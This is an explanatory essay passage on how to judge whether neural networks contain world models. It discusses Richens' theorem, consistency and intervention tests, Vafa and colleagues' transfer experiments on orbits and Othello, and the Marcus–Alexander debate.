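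The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent also has to observe the full state and choose its actions without randomness. Richens and colleagues prove that the result doesn't extend to agents that care only about the outcome of their next action. The choices of such an agent can be optimal and still reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

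In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. A version of the procedure still recovered the transitions with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The agent may choose at random, as long as its failure rate is below one half, and it may observe only part of the state. Cifuentes also shows that the agent must be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem requires.

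The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model but, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, not that the agent uses a model to plan. A table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem, and an observer could extract the transition probabilities from it in the same way.

The theorem doesn't apply to an autoencoder, which has no goals and takes no actions. It also doesn't apply to an agent that has learned only one task. DreamerV3's high reward on CartPole, despite its poor rollouts, is therefore consistent with the theorem.

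### Answers that agree with one another

A system with a single model should give compatible answers to different questions. Suppose it places city A 4 units from city B, B 3 units from city C, and A 9 units from C. No map can have these distances, because the route through B would be shorter than the straight line from A to C. Distances can also be consistent within every group of three cities and still not fit on a flat map. If the system places four cities all 4 units from one another, any three of them form a possible triangle, but all four can only be the corners of a pyramid.

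Researchers can run such tests without inspecting the network's internals or knowing the true distances. The taxi study applied a similar standard when it checked whether a network allowed the same continuations after two routes that end at the same place.

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Marcus reports that ChatGPT correctly told him that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but a reader sent him a chess game in which it made that move. It evidently did not play by the rule it had stated. Marcus wrote in 2025 about systems that newer ones have since replaced, so the example illustrates the test better than it describes current systems.

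A system can pass a consistency test and still be wrong, as a perfectly drawn map of an invented country would. An accurate system can also fail. One that correctly repeated Swiss train times would fail a test based on flat maps, because the real times don't fit on a flat map. Before using a consistency test, one has to know which relations the environment obeys.

### A model that the system uses

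Davis objected that even if a probe can find a map in a language model, the language model might never use it. Marcus adds that the whole point of a world model is to be used for other purposes, such as navigation or robotics, and that one without such uses hardly counts as a world model. On this view, changing a system's world model should change what the system does. Chen and colleagues tried to show such an effect by replacing Tokyo's location with that of Buenos Aires.

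This standard rules out maps that exist only in the probe, but a simple thermostat meets it. The thermostat's metal strip bends as the room warms and switches off the heating, and bending the strip by hand changes the thermostat's behaviour. The strip tracks one variable, the room's temperature, but few people would call it a world model. The standard may also exclude a driver who knows the whole city but follows a familiar route by habit, because changing her knowledge of a distant street would not affect that trip.

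An autoencoder without connections that bypass its code meets this bar almost automatically, because everything specific to an input has to reach the decoder through the code. But this shows only that the decoder needs the code to reconstruct the input. A stricter bar would also require that changing the trolley's position in the code leaves the rest of the picture unchanged.

Richens and colleagues raise a more general problem with tests that alter a representation. In these tests, researchers expect the agent to adapt its behaviour sensibly, as if the world had changed. Richens and Everitt prove in another theorem that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must already have a causal model. Using such adaptation to prove that a model exists therefore risks assuming the conclusion.

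### Transfer to new problems

People who understand a system can usually answer new questions about it after a few examples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) bases a test of neural networks on this idea. A few examples always fit more than one rule, so any learner must favor some rules over others, a tendency called its inductive bias. A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should favor rules based on masses, relative positions and velocities.

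This standard can separate a useful code from raw pixels. A linear function of a two-number code has three unknowns, so its values at three points not on one line determine it, while a linear function of a 4,096-pixel picture has 4,097 unknowns. The code and the picture may both contain a city's position, but a learner needs far fewer examples to use it from the code.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. The transformer predicted planets' positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. They then made 100 small data sets in which the target was a simple function of the Newtonian state, and trained a copy of the transformer on each. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

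The researchers also trained the network to predict the force of gravity on each planet, using 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples. It predicted the rest poorly. A simple method that received the true state and averaged the two most similar examples did well, so the examples were enough for a learner that already had the right variables.

In a larger test, a search for a formula that described the network's predicted forces found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's law, which makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. One of the formulas was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance.

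An orbit doesn't always reveal a planet's mass. A light planet and a heavy one can follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun, although gravity pulls harder on the heavy one. A network could therefore predict motion by Newton's laws and still lack the planet's mass, which it needs to calculate the force.

Two results avoid this problem. For our solar system, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces in each planet's sequence so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of the masses. The predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the two orbits together determine both masses. The formula for its forces was again wrong. It was m₁/eʳ, where r is the distance.

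The same method gave mixed results on simpler environments. For an agent moving along a line of five positions, the best network scored 0.78 for treating equal states alike and 0.92 for telling different states apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. In Othello, a transformer trained on the game scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the same measures, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves therefore did not make the transformer any better at using the board for new tasks.

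A further experiment suggests why. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the board, it often got the pieces wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. The network had apparently learned enough about the board to predict the next move, which was all its training had required.

### Kepler's model and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of the failure on how the network received its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own list of initially random numbers, so the lists for neighbouring intervals were unrelated at first. After training, a linear probe on these lists recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a network can't calculate gravity without accurate distances, although they acknowledge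 that it might store them nonlinearly.

They then trained transformers on a simpler problem, a single planet orbiting a fixed sun, with plain coordinates as input. They added noise to the past positions during training so the transformers would learn to correct small errors. The result depended on how many past positions each transformer received.

| Past positions the network receives | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
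|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

When given 100 past positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler did, but when given only two, it seems to calculate the force, as Newton did. This is good evidence that a network's design affects what it represents, but the evidence consists of probe scores, which bear only on the least demanding standard for a world model. Liu and colleagues only speculate that the Newtonian network would do better on unfamiliar problems. On the orbits they tested, the networks with longer histories predicted more accurately.

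They conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a world model. By that standard, Kepler would not have had a world model of the solar system, because he described the planets' orbits very accurately but could not derive the forces. It seems more reasonable to say that Kepler had a model of the solar system and Newton had one that covered more.

The transfer test can also be too lenient. The method that averaged the two most similar examples has no rule for how planets move, and it predicted forces well only because the researchers gave it the true state.

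### Marcus's explicit representations

Marcus defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of a set of entities in some part of the world. A database of people and their addresses qualifies, as does the software in a video game that keeps track of characters and their positions. Such a model may be incomplete or sometimes inaccurate, but a program can look up an entry, reason from it and update it when the facts change. Marcus objects that nobody can point to the place in a language model where all its information about one person is stored.

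An explicit map is reliable because, if a city moves, one change to its coordinates corrects every distance, direction and route that depends on them. Park's network, by contrast, learned the distances for the Atlantis cities but could not use them to work out angles.

An autoencoder meets only part of this definition. A decoder that has learned to calculate distances contains a persistent map in its weights, but updating that map requires more training. The code for a camera image updates with each new image, but an ordinary autoencoder doesn't keep the old code, so a trolley that rolls behind a screen disappears from the new one.

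In a footnote, Marcus contrasts his definition with that of Richens and colleagues, who define a world model as a function for predicting the next state. He suspects that such a function will not be enough for general intelligence, but he concedes that a broad reading of "state" might cover any sort of model. A database of addresses meets Marcus's definition without predicting anything, while a neural network can meet the other by approximating a transition function, even if it has no separate entry for each object.

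Marcus's complaint about language models could also apply to people, since nobody can point to the part of a brain that stores everything a person has learned about an acquaintance. He credits even ants with models because an ant can wander about and then return directly home, which is a test of the ant's behaviour rather than of explicit storage.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who debated Marcus before the release of GPT-4, argues that human world models are approximate too. He thinks people have messy patterns of thought that resemble a formal model when they work well. He asked a five-year-old the questions that Marcus had asked GPT-3, and the child got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. He also cites the Linda puzzle, in which many people judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

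One child is a tiny sample, and verbal questions don't test whether she can find her way home. But the Linda puzzle is a problem for any standard that requires perfect consistency, because most people would fail that standard. This is a reason to treat consistency as a matter of degree, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 was consistent enough. Alexander himself says he is close to 50–50 on whether larger networks of the same kind would develop full world-modelling ability.

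### The bars applied to five systems

The table applies all six bars to a stored list of straight-line distances, three kinds of autoencoder, and a route planner that searches a street map. An asterisk marks a verdict based on reasoning rather than measurement.

| Bar | Stored list of distances | Linear autoencoder of distances | Nonlinear image autoencoder | Autoencoder with action-conditioned predictor | Route planner with a map |
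|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the state | Yes* | Yes* | Roughly, but not where places look alike | Positions well, velocities less well | Yes* |
| Relations match | Yes* | Partly, because the map may be stretched or slanted* | Weakly | No guarantee* | Yes* |
| Predictions follow actions | No* | No* | No* | For a few steps, then errors grow | Yes, for turns* |
| Answers agree | Yes* | Yes, if the loss is zero* | Untested | Doubtful* | Yes* |
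| Behaviour depends on the model | No, because it has no behaviour* | Yes, in redrawing the table* | Yes, in redrawing the image* | Yes, in the Doom game | Yes* |
| Transfers to new problems | No* | To new cities and simple new quantities* | Untested | Untested | To new destinations, but not to unmapped towns* |

The measured verdicts for the image autoencoder come from Minecraft. Those for the autoencoder with a predictor come from both the control tasks and Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment, so no single system received all of them. The verdict on whether the autoencoder with a predictor gives consistent answers is doubtful. Two sequences of actions that lead to the same state should produce the same code, but this is unlikely when long rollouts drift from the truth.

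The stored list does at least as well as the linear autoencoder on four of the six bars, although it has learned nothing. These bars test whether a system contains the right information and can answer consistently from it, and a complete record can do both. Unlike the list, the autoencoder can place a new city from its distances to the old ones without storing another row.

The route planner does well throughout, but engineers supplied its map and wrote its search program, so a strong result in the table doesn't imply that learning contributed to it. The planner would not count as a world model under Zhu's definition, which requires a learned representation, though it is close to the ideal case under Marcus's.

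### A dispute about words or about behaviour

People can test whether they disagree only about a word by avoiding it and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Suppose two engineers agree that a linear autoencoder has found the plane on which the cities lie, that its map is stretched, and that it contains no rule for movement. If one calls this a world model and the other doesn't, they still expect the same result from any experiment and disagree only about the term.

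The dispute over language models and geography includes a question about behaviour that one can settle without defining "world model". Marcus agrees that much depends on what one means by a model, but Davis would bet at very long odds that a language model doesn't use the city positions that a probe finds.

Marcus and Alexander expected much of the same behaviour in the short term. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures of reasoning in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he also thought they could.

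Alexander gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a deep-learning language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, perhaps doing better than a ten-year-old. He gave the same chance that general AI would descend from such systems without people deliberately adding the kind of symbolic machinery Marcus favours. Marcus, however, expects systems without explicit models to remain unreliable.

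Even if a system answered every question correctly, Marcus, as Alexander understands him, could respond that it is only using something like a giant lookup table. Researchers can also test this objection in some environments. If a network gave all the distances between Park's cities accurately but had far too few weights to store them one by one, it would have to calculate them from something much closer to a map.
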